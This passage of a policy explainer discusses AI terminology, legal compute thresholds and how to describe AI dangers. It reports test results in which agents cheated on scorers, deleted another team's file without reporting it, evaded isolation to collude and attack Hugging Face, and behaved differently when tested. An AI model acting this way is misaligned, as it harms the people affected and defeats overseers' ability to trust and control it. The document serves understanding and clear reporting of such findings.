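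Two American advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), have made this complaint to legislators. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) list things that people call AI, including companion chatbots, résumé scanners, software that sets rents, facial recognition, spam filters and Google Maps. They write that none of that year's "AI bills" regulated all of these. They argue that using one name for them all turns every bill into a referendum on technological progress. Opponents can then warn that a narrow rule will delay a cure for cancer, even if it only deals with fake intimate images. A bill to stop chatbots from conducting therapy is much harder to attack in this way, because legislators can see what it would cover.

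A general term is still sometimes necessary, and "automated systems", which Williams and Winters suggest in place of "AI", isn't more precise. It covers everything on their list and arguably household appliances such as washing machines. A government that wants a register of all the software its departments use to make decisions about people needs a broad category, and a list of named technologies would soon be out of date. People will also keep using "AI". Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls the term a misnomer but accepts that it is too late to change general usage, and asks only that scientists and doctors prefer specific terms for specific tools. The same division makes sense for legislation. "AI" can go in the title, where people will look for it, and the clauses that impose duties can name the specific tool, such as a chatbot or hiring software.

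### The case against "frontier AI"

Critics of "frontier AI" object more to its connotations than to its scope. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) calls for people to reject the label outright. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) argues that the idea of land up for grabs gave people permission for conquest and exploitation in American history, and that the drive to advance AI could do so again. It gives the example of Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of which described murder and child abuse.

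Others have objected that the label "frontier AI" comes from the companies it describes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named their industry body the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Guest warned that anyone who used the term might seem more sympathetic to industry. When the British government put "frontier AI" at the centre of its summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, Jack Stilgoe, a participant, complained that it had missed a chance to lead on regulation and left too much to the AI industry. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) starts from his complaint to trace the term's origin.

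These connotations vary with the audience. One of the people Guest consulted associated "frontier" with colonialism, while in Washington the word has a long record of success, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act on science funding. The Kenyan case is evidence of bad working conditions, but it doesn't show that the word "frontier" had anything to do with them. The strongest reason to keep the word is that it now has a legal meaning, and a writer who avoids it in Sacramento or Albany will confuse people who have to apply the law. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* argues that the dispute over definitions matters less than designing a policy that catches the most worrying capabilities. Where no statute is involved, "the most capable AI models" is two words longer but avoids these associations.

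A less noticed problem is that specialists use "frontier" in two ways. Guest uses it for the few most advanced models at a given moment, so a model stops counting as frontier when enough better ones appear. In an influential 2023 paper that Guest quotes, Anderljung and colleagues applied it to highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such a model remains dangerous after its rivals overtake it. An official who has heard only the first meaning may assume that last year's models no longer need watching.

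### "Open source" and "open weight"

Some labels, such as "open-weight", describe who can get hold of a model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it and alter it.

"Open source" comes from ordinary software, where it means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code a program is built from. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the code that trained it and the training data, or at least a detailed description of the data. Companies often call a model open source when they have published only its weights.

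An official who hears "open source" may infer that outside experts can see how the developer made the model, check what went into it and find its faults, as they can with open-source software. Published weights don't allow this, because they are billions of numbers, and an expert can't simply read them to find out what the model learned or from which documents. Outsiders can run useful tests on the model, but the training data may remain secret.

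When a model's weights are published, the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and users can remove built-in safeguards by training the model further. This is true whatever else the developer has released. An official who doesn't know this may also assume that the developer can fix or withdraw a faulty model, as a company can with a product that runs on its own servers.

The distinction has legal consequences in Europe. The Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* reports that providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's obligations if they meet certain conditions. According to the guidelines (European Commission, 2025), these conditions concern public access to the weights and to information on the model's architecture and use. Publishing the weights alone may not be enough,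 but a model can qualify even if its training data is private. The safest term in a briefing is "open-weight", with the explanation "anyone can download and run it".

### How a legal definition fixes a label

Courts can't correct a loose term in a statute the way people can in conversation. Maas notes that courts in many jurisdictions interpret terms by their ordinary meaning, so a law that mentioned "advanced AI" without defining it might cover systems its drafters never had in mind. He lists six requirements for a good legal definition, taken from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett: it should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Other scholars would add that a developer should be able to tell in advance whether the law will apply to a model, ideally before building it.

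New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, shows how drafters turn a loose label into a fixed one. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended it, narrows the category in stages:

1. An artificial intelligence model is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.
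2. A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that was trained on a broad data set, is designed for generality of output and is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
3. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
4. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

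The operations are additions, multiplications and similar arithmetic steps that computers carry out during training. The law refers to the total number of operations, not the number per second. Readers unused to powers of ten can easily miss that 10^26 is ten times as large as 10^25.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the same threshold and description of a foundation model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the count of operations includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) as well as the original training run. New York's bill has the same rule. The category is therefore wider than "trained with more than 10^26 operations" might suggest.

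The figures are partly the result of bargaining. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that changes to SB 53 meant to satisfy its opponents included a higher revenue threshold for large developers. The first version of New York's RAISE Act counted only models whose computation cost more than $100 million and models distilled from them, meaning smaller models trained on a larger one's output (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version has no cost test and doesn't mention distilled models, so a briefing from early 2026 that explains "frontier model" under New York law may already be wrong.

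The EU defines a similar group of models differently and uses other labels. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video (CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Extra obligations apply to a smaller group, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

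An important difference from the American laws is that a provider in the EU can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify the classification, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. In California, a model above the threshold is a frontier model regardless of its capabilities.

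### One model under three laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a chatbot model on a broad data set, using 3×10^25 operations in all, and offers it in Europe, California and New York.

| Law | Threshold | The model's training, relative to the threshold | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | 3 times | General-purpose model, presumed to have systemic risk |
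| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | 30% | Not a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | more than 10^26 | 30% | Not a frontier model |

In Europe the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The company can then argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

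In the two American states, the company's revenue does not affect how the law treats this model, because the $500 million test applies only to developers of frontier models and this model is not one. If the company has also trained a larger model that qualifies, it has duties as a large frontier developer, but they concern the larger model.

Further training can change the result. If the company uses another 8×10^25 operations for fine-tuning and other training after the original run, the total rises to 1.1×10^26 and the chatbot becomes a frontier model in both states, though its European classification stays the same. If the model could only transcribe speech, it wouldn't count as general-purpose in the EU even with the same amount of training, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes, and it would probably fail the American test for a foundation model as well.

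The company's lobbyist could truthfully describe its model to an official in Sacramento as "not a frontier model". An official in Brussels who read the same description might conclude that the model was too weak to need extra scrutiny, although EU law presumes it is capable enough to need it. Adding "under California law" would prevent the mistake.

### What a compute threshold misses

Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for the current thresholds and describes several ways they go wrong. As methods improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with much less training. They can also use distillation or related techniques to make a small model that reproduces much of a large one's behaviour with a fraction of the computation. Newer reasoning models,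 which work through a problem at length before they answer, do much of their computation after training, while people are using them. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

More models also cross the threshold every year. When the Biden administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, a model that legally counts as a "frontier model" could be many generations behind the most advanced models.

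Even careful analysts lose track of which models a threshold covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current foundation model meets California's threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But Grok 3 had passed the threshold seven months before California enacted the law in September 2025. The same passage estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model meets the threshold. A legislator who relied on that claim would think the law was a precaution against future models, when it already applied to products on sale.

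Maas gives an earlier example of the same problem. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers became faster. Even so, the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries. He calls this governance misspecification, in which the measure a law uses gradually stops matching the law's purpose.

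Compute thresholds persist because they are easy to apply. A large training run takes months of planning, and before it begins, the company knows roughly how many operations it will use but can't predict as reliably what the finished model will be able to do. A definition based on capabilities would follow the danger more closely, but regulators would have to agree on tests, and a developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars before discovering that the law applied.

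The EU's combination is a reasonable compromise. The threshold creates a presumption that the provider can rebut with evidence about capabilities, and the Commission can revise the threshold or add other indicators as the technology changes (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*). SB 53 only requires an annual reassessment. Maldonado wants Congress to go further by having a federal AI standards body develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

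None of the three laws quite fits the adviser's worry about hospital networks. A small downloadable model that had learned from a larger model how to break into computers could take far fewer than 10^25 operations to train. It would not count as a frontier model in California or be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe. A minister who asked whether the law already covered "frontier AI" would correctly be told that it did, but the law would not protect the hospital from this model.

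## How to describe what could go wrong

The usual words for the dangers of AI are short and familiar, which makes them easy to misread. An official who hasn't heard the term "instrumental convergence" may ask what it means, but few would ask an adviser to define "safety". The table compares two readings of the most common words. The entries in the third column are informed guesses.

| Word | What a specialist often means | What an official may hear | Plainer wording |
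|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing serious damage that nobody intended | Privacy, bias, child protection | "stopping AI agents from acting against instructions" |
| Security | Protecting models from theft and attack | National security in general | "keeping thieves away from the model's files" |
| Risk | A bad event that may happen | An entry in a risk register, or harm that has already happened | Name the event and who gets hurt |
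| Alignment | Making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend | Matching another country's rules, or sharing the public's values | "it does what the operator asked" |
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or stop a system | Dependence on foreign suppliers, or a film plot | "the operator could not shut it down" |
| Hallucination | False output that reads as if it were true | A rare malfunction | "it cited a court case that does not exist" |
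| Deception, scheming | Output or actions that mislead people, often in pursuit of a goal | Malice | Compare what the system reported with what it had done |
| Reward hacking | Getting a good score without doing the task as intended | A break-in, perhaps at a bank | "it got a pass mark without doing the work" |

### "Safety", "security" and *anquan*

People who work on advanced AI often use "safety" to mean preventing dangerous AI behaviour that nobody intended. Legislators tend to think of something closer to consumer protection, such as whether a chatbot leaks personal data, treats job applicants unfairly or harms children. Both uses are legitimate, but which one people have in mind affects how they budget for safety.

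A single organisation may use "safety" to cover many kinds of risk. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests in nine areas. It lists four as catastrophic risks (chemical misuse, biological misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five as general risks (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). A minister who promised to "expand AI safety testing" could keep that promise by funding work in any of the nine areas.

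In English, "safety" usually means protection from harm caused by the system itself, and "security" means protection from hostile people, such as spies who steal a model's weights. The distinction is less clear when somebody misuses a working model. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving advice on chemical weapons, the user has attacked the chatbot's defences, but it is the public who need protection. The choice of word can also determine who reads a paper. A paper on "security" tends to go to an interior ministry or an intelligence agency, and one on "safety" to a technology department. This is one reason the renaming of government AI safety institutes matters.

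The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese speakers usually distinguish the two by the words around it, so *shipin anquan* is food safety and *guojia anquan* is national security. With "artificial intelligence", either translation is possible. China's technical framework of September 2024 is officially titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English, but it also covers data leaks and cyberattacks. An American who saw only the title might expect a document about models that misbehave. In a meeting, an interpreter who chose "security" could make a remark about unreliable models sound like one about espionage.

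American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have compiled a shared glossary of AI terms. It helps people who consult it, but a speaker in a live discussion does better to describe the event they want to prevent. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, but "nobody can steal the model" and "the model does not act against its operator's instructions" both stay clear in translation.

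### "Risk", "harm" and "catastrophic risk"

Harm is damage to someone, while risk is the possibility of it. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A specialist can therefore call a risk high while agreeing that nobody has been hurt so far. An official who treats the two words as synonyms may hear a contradiction and ask who has been harmed. Specialists add to the confusion by using "risk" for both an event ("loss of control is a risk") and its likelihood ("the risk is 10%").

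Officials' documents tend to be vague about risk. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of AI committees in 18 US states and compared the risks in them with an academic catalogue. The committees emphasised benefits more than risks. They discussed risks briefly, gave few specifics and tended to treat each one in isolation, whereas researchers stress how a technology combines with its social setting. The comparison favours the researchers' priorities, and Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that neither group's perspective is ideal. Still, an adviser would give such a committee more to work with by describing one concrete event, with a victim and a cause, than by adding "risks to security, employment and democracy" to its list.

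In California, "catastrophic risk" has a fixed legal meaning. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
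- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition is both broader and narrower than the ordinary phrase. It can cover 50 serious injuries, about the toll of a bad train crash and far less than the human extinction some specialists have in mind. But if chatbots contributed to 60 suicides in separate households over a year, the definition would exclude those deaths, because they were not a single incident and the chatbots did none of the listed things. A $2 billion cyberattack would qualify if a model acted alone, but probably not if criminals directed it step by step.

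The wording of a legal term is a poor guide to its threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 used "critical harm", which sounds milder than California's "catastrophic risk", but its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries was about twice as high. A briefing that uses either term should give its numerical threshold.

### "Alignment"

The word "alignment" doesn't specify what should agree with what. In London and Brussels it often means bringing one country's regulations into line with another's. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that in public debate the word also suggests moral harmony between AI and human values. In technical work it usually refers to narrower measures, such as how well a model's output matches answers that people preferred. An official can therefore mistake progress on those measures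 for assurance that AI is in harmony with human values.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits (deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour), and discusses where each method falls short. The statement "the model is well aligned" therefore summarises results from imperfect methods, and a briefing should name the results that matter to the decision.

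The word "alignment" also doesn't specify whose goals the system follows. A model that faithfully helps a fraudster write scam letters is aligned with its user, though not with its developer or the victims. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said of choosing a model, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default". A purchasing officer would need to know whether "reasonable alignment" meant refusing to help with weapons, following the employer's instructions or leaving other people's files alone.

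LaCroix and colleagues suggest that we could simply say a misaligned system has a bug or a design defect. "Design defect" works well in legislation because product liability law already holds manufacturers responsible for such defects. "Bug" is more misleading because it implies that a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, but nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line. LaCroix and colleagues themselves describe a shift from debugging code before release to managing a system's behaviour afterwards.

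### "Loss of control" in law, science and testing

Speakers in the Lords debate used "loss of control" to mean different things, and official definitions don't agree either. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from Gray Swan's tests that makes the differences easier to see. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that software teams don't have to rebuild the same components. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

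| Where the phrase or idea appears | What it takes to count | Does the deleted file count? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | A model evades its developer's or user's control, and the incident passes the threshold for casualties or damage | No |
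| SB 53, incidents that developers must report | "Loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No |
| Gray Swan's tracker | A category that includes cheating on ordinary tasks | Yes |

Gray Swan's category is broad because testers who want early warning have to measure small cases. An agent that ignores limits on small tasks may also ignore them on large ones. But the tracker lists loss of control among its catastrophic risks, so an official who saw a score of 62.8% under that heading could reasonably conclude that most tests had ended in an emergency.

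The phrase "evading control" in SB 53 covers only the active form of loss of control in the 2025 scientific report. A government could also lose control passively, by slowly coming to depend on systems it couldn't understand, without any model evading control. An adviser concerned about this should describe the dependence directly, because an official in Sacramento may assume that the law already covers it.

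### The case against words that suggest a mind

"Hallucinate", "deceive" and "scheme" describe what a machine did in terms that people normally use for minds. Journalists like these words. In August 2026 Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, covered a British evaluation under a headline about "rogue" agents and "a heap of deception". The article's summary was more useful to an official because it reported that the agents "took unauthorized actions online". Researchers use such words too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists "strategic deception" as one of its five categories of risk, alongside cyber offence and self-replication. Someone reading the technical report can look up the experiments that the term refers to, but a minister who hears it in a briefing doesn't have them to explain what it means.

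Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy blurs the difference between a system's output and an institution's choice to act on it. People chose the training data, the threshold and the use, and they should answer for the result. Brookings recommends that statutes use verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for the person or body whose act has legal effect. A rule can state which contractor runs a face-matching program, who trained it and on what data, instead of saying "AI verifies identity".

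Specific descriptions also help with procurement. A buyer can enforce a contract that specifies the image conditions and the acceptable error rate, but has little to test if the contract only requires software that can "see an apple". "Hallucination" is similarly vague because it covers problems with different remedies, including missing source material, unclear prompts, manipulated training data and plausible text that nobody checked. A department that bought a tool to "reduce hallucinations" might need a better document archive instead.

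LaCroix and colleagues make a more pointed accusation, that people in AI benefit from using a word in more than one sense at a time. They call this strategic polysemy (polysemy means that one word has several related meanings), and they coin "glosslighting" for the version they find in AI. A speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience takes it in the everyday sense, and the speaker can retreat to the technical definition when someone objects. Their examples include an influential paper by Wei and colleagues, whose title says that a way of prompting models "elicits reasoning", although its text leaves open whether the models reason.

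LaCroix and colleagues argue that researchers are responsible for misunderstandings they can foresee, even if they have no bad intentions, and that scare quotes and footnotes don't remove that responsibility. AI researcher Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976, when he mocked colleagues who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

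For people who talk to journalists and policymakers, LaCroix and colleagues provide a table of literal replacements. Some would serve an official better than others:

| Term | Replacement, in shortened form | How it would work in a briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A model in a control loop with memory, tools and a way of selecting tasks | Accurate, once the writer explains what the tools can do |
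| Honesty | Reliability on specific benchmarks | Prompts the useful question of which benchmarks |
| Hallucination | Output that diverges from the training distribution | Fails to mention that the output is false |
| Scheming | Goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives | Leaves out anything the system does besides writing |
| Superintelligence | A speculative, non-existent scaling trajectory | Gives an opinion about the future instead of a definition |

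The entry for "hallucination" also conflicts with the paper's own explanation, in which LaCroix and colleagues describe an invented citation as a statistically likely sequence given the training data. That is nearly the opposite of diverging from the data. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether policymakers understand the replacement terms. Technical language can be as opaque as metaphor, and a plain description such as "It cited a court case that does not exist" avoids both.

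### The case for keeping them

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic defence of such words in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). His method for predicting a complex system is to "treat the object whose behavior is to be predicted as a rational agent". Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by tracing its circuits. On this view, it is reasonable to say "the agent was trying to get a high score" if that description helps people predict what the agent will do next, whether or not anything in the machine resembles a human wish.

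Researchers who use words such as "deception" often add a similar caveat. A paper on language models by Ji-An and colleagues uses such terms "without implying human-like neural mechanisms, consciousness, or philosophical equivalence" between models and people. LaCroix and colleagues quote the paper disapprovingly.

There is some evidence that the word "cheating" can help people predict how agents will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty. An official who thought of cheating as a habit would have expected this, while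 one who had read only a technical description of how an agent passed the first problem might have thought the matter was closed.

The human comparison fails elsewhere in the same experiments. People who see a colleague caught cheating often become more careful, but most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when its label said "rejected". Much of this behaviour may be imitation of earlier text, with no intention behind it. The word "cheat" is therefore useful for guessing what an agent will do, as long as someone checks the guesses.

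Mechanical wording can also make a serious event sound dull. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Agents in the test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The phrase "goal-conditioned text" does not convey how serious this was. Brookings' rule of naming the responsible company still applies, because OpenAI built and ran the agents. But "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" would wrongly suggest that staff ordered the attack. An accurate account needs the agents as the subject of one sentence and the company as the subject of another.

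### Turner's warning to researchers

Specialists misread these words too, according to Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher whose *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) builds on McDermott's complaint. His most important example is "reward". In one common training method, a program scores an AI system's actions, and the training procedure uses the score, called the reward, to adjust the system. Because the name suggests something the system wants, a researcher may assume that a capable system will try to get as much reward as possible, perhaps by seizing the machinery that issues it. Turner thinks this probably has the causality backwards, because the reward shapes the system during training and need not become its goal.

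He makes similar objections to "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "schemers". He concedes that researchers need some of these terms to talk to colleagues, but asks them to at least replace the terms in their own thinking. He estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". He also made the far larger claim that much of the case for AI accident risk rests on these word games, but said in a later comment that he had not meant the essay to support that claim.

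Several people who replied accepted the point about suggestive names but rejected the larger claim. One argued that you could replace "reward" in Ajeya Cotra's well-known argument for AI risk with a neutral phrase for whatever reinforced the behaviour, and the argument "would stand totally fine". Turner thought that Cotra's argument relied heavily on the word. Anyone can test a briefing the same way, by replacing a suggestive word with a plain description and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the conclusion depended on the word's connotations rather than on an argument.

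Another reader, who used "expectation" to mean a weighted average and did not want to prove it every time, proposed "policing arguments rather than language". Turner answered that he rarely criticised a word alone. He had repeatedly noticed a bad word, talked to the person who used it, and found reasoning mistakes that matched its connotations. A further reply said it takes effort to keep two possible meanings in mind through a long conversation, and suggested asking for a typical example as soon as somebody says "optimizer". An official can also ask for a typical example when somebody says "scheming".

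This was an argument among specialists on a discussion forum, and nobody measured how often the names cause errors. Still, it weakens the common excuse that experts at least know what they mean by their jargon.

### A sentence that both sides can accept

A description of an AI danger can satisfy both camps if it states what the system did, under what conditions, how often and with what consequence. Critics of mind words get a claim that somebody can check, and their opponents get the alarming behaviour in full view. These examples use invented figures:

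| Short version | Full version |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot hallucinates." | "When lawyers asked for precedents, 3 of the chatbot's 40 answers cited a case that does not exist, and one of these reached a court." |
| "The agent deceived its overseers." | "In 6 of 50 trials in which a test failed, the agent reported that it had passed, and the team released faulty software twice." |
| "The model is misaligned." | "Told not to contact customers, the model emailed them in 2 of 200 trials, which disclosed 11 people's addresses." |

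Writers most often leave out the conditions under which a behavior was observed. In one of Vaid's settings, agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Reporting either percentage without its conditions would be misleading.

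A prediction about what the system will do elsewhere should go in a separate sentence with its own evidence. "The agent may do the same with medical records" is a reasonable concern after the second example, but the trials did not measure it.

The pattern is also useful where a mind word has legal force. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents in which a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The requirement covers only incidents that happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and that demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer can't replace "deceptive" in that clause, but to apply it they need to know what the model did, in what setting and with what consequence.

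### What "cheated" means in Gray Swan's figures

Gray Swan's test of reward hacking is a good example of the pattern, because its headline figures spread quickly, along with the word "cheated". Gray Swan gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

According to Faisal, three kinds of behaviour counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. The deleted build-cache file shows how far this definition is from the everyday meaning. A person who threw out a colleague's files while clearing space would be careless or inconsiderate, but few people would call that cheating. Failing to report the deletion makes it worse, but an official who hears "cheated"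 will probably imagine forged results.

An adviser could write to a minister: "In safety tests published in December 2026, AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks sometimes interfered with the scoring, defeated the purpose of the task or overstepped a limit. This happened in fewer than 1 in 100 runs with the best of 20 models and more than 60 in 100 with the worst. In one run, an agent deleted a large file that another team needed, without reporting it." The minister doesn't have to decide whether a machine can cheat to understand this, and it takes about twenty seconds to read aloud.

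Even a correct figure is easy to misstate. Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system in 62.8% "of scenarios", but Gray Swan defines the score as a share of runs, averaged over the scenarios. Each of the 25 scenarios is 4% of the total, so no model could have cheated in 0.8% of them. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A score near 63% could come from an agent that cheats in about five of every eight runs whatever the task, or from one that cheats nearly every time in 16 scenarios and never in the other nine. A buyer could avoid the second agent's cheating by keeping it away from certain tasks.

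Small gaps between models' scores mean little because each score is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, are only just outside that range, and their scores are uncertain too. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by uncertainty, so an official can safely conclude that models differ a great deal, but not that the second-placed model is better than the fifth.

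The percentages don't apply to everyday use either. Tests of cheating need tasks where cheating is possible, and much office work offers fewer opportunities. But cheating could be worse in real use, since agents increasingly work in teams, where Vaid found that one visible instance of cheating can spread to other agents. A model may also recognise a fixed test and behave differently in it, according to OpenAI's account of its own methods.

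Nor can an official compare the scores with another tester's. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, contrasts several audits of AI models on cybersecurity tasks:

| Audit | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US standards agency NIST | Test logs that contained cheating | 0.3% |
| Meerkat study | Successful attempts that involved cheating | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |
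| Kouremetis, recalculated | All attempts that passed by cheating | about 15% |

The last two rows describe the same results. Models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so passes by cheating made up 15.4% of all attempts. A campaigner and a company could each pick the figure they preferred without stating anything false. "Every model cheated" is an even weaker description, because a model counts as having cheated if it did so in a single run. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that result for five models tested at the UK AI Security Institute.

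A low score on one test also doesn't guarantee general safety. When Gray Swan tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material that agents read, Google's newest models were among the strongest, although they had done worse than OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's on cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Purchasing officers should know that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

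Officials will be most tempted to extrapolate from low-stakes cheating to higher stakes. Cawley (2026) draws this inference in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Two findings give it some support. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, and Vaid's agents carried cheating from one problem to the next. Neither result shows how much damage to expect from a model with a given score on the tracker.

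For evidence on consequences, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier labelled the reports, and nobody verified the events. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, 17.1% a significant cost to recover and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Gray Swan's score is a rate, but it gives trivial and ruinous breaches equal weight. Multiplying Gray Swan's 62.8% by this 3.4% would therefore give a meaningless estimate of the chance of a disaster. An official deciding whether to let an agent handle benefit payments should ask for a trial on benefit payments that records the number of errors and what it took to correct each one.

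## How to say how likely a danger is

Once ministers understand what could go wrong, they usually ask how likely it is. Most people answer with a verbal probability, a word such as "likely" or "possible" used in place of a number. The best-known warning about this habit comes from Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the drafting of US national intelligence estimates.

In March 1951 the board considered whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then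 asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

The phrase had therefore misled its readers and hidden a disagreement among the people who wrote it. This is Kent's account alone, written almost fourteen years later, but he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own office.

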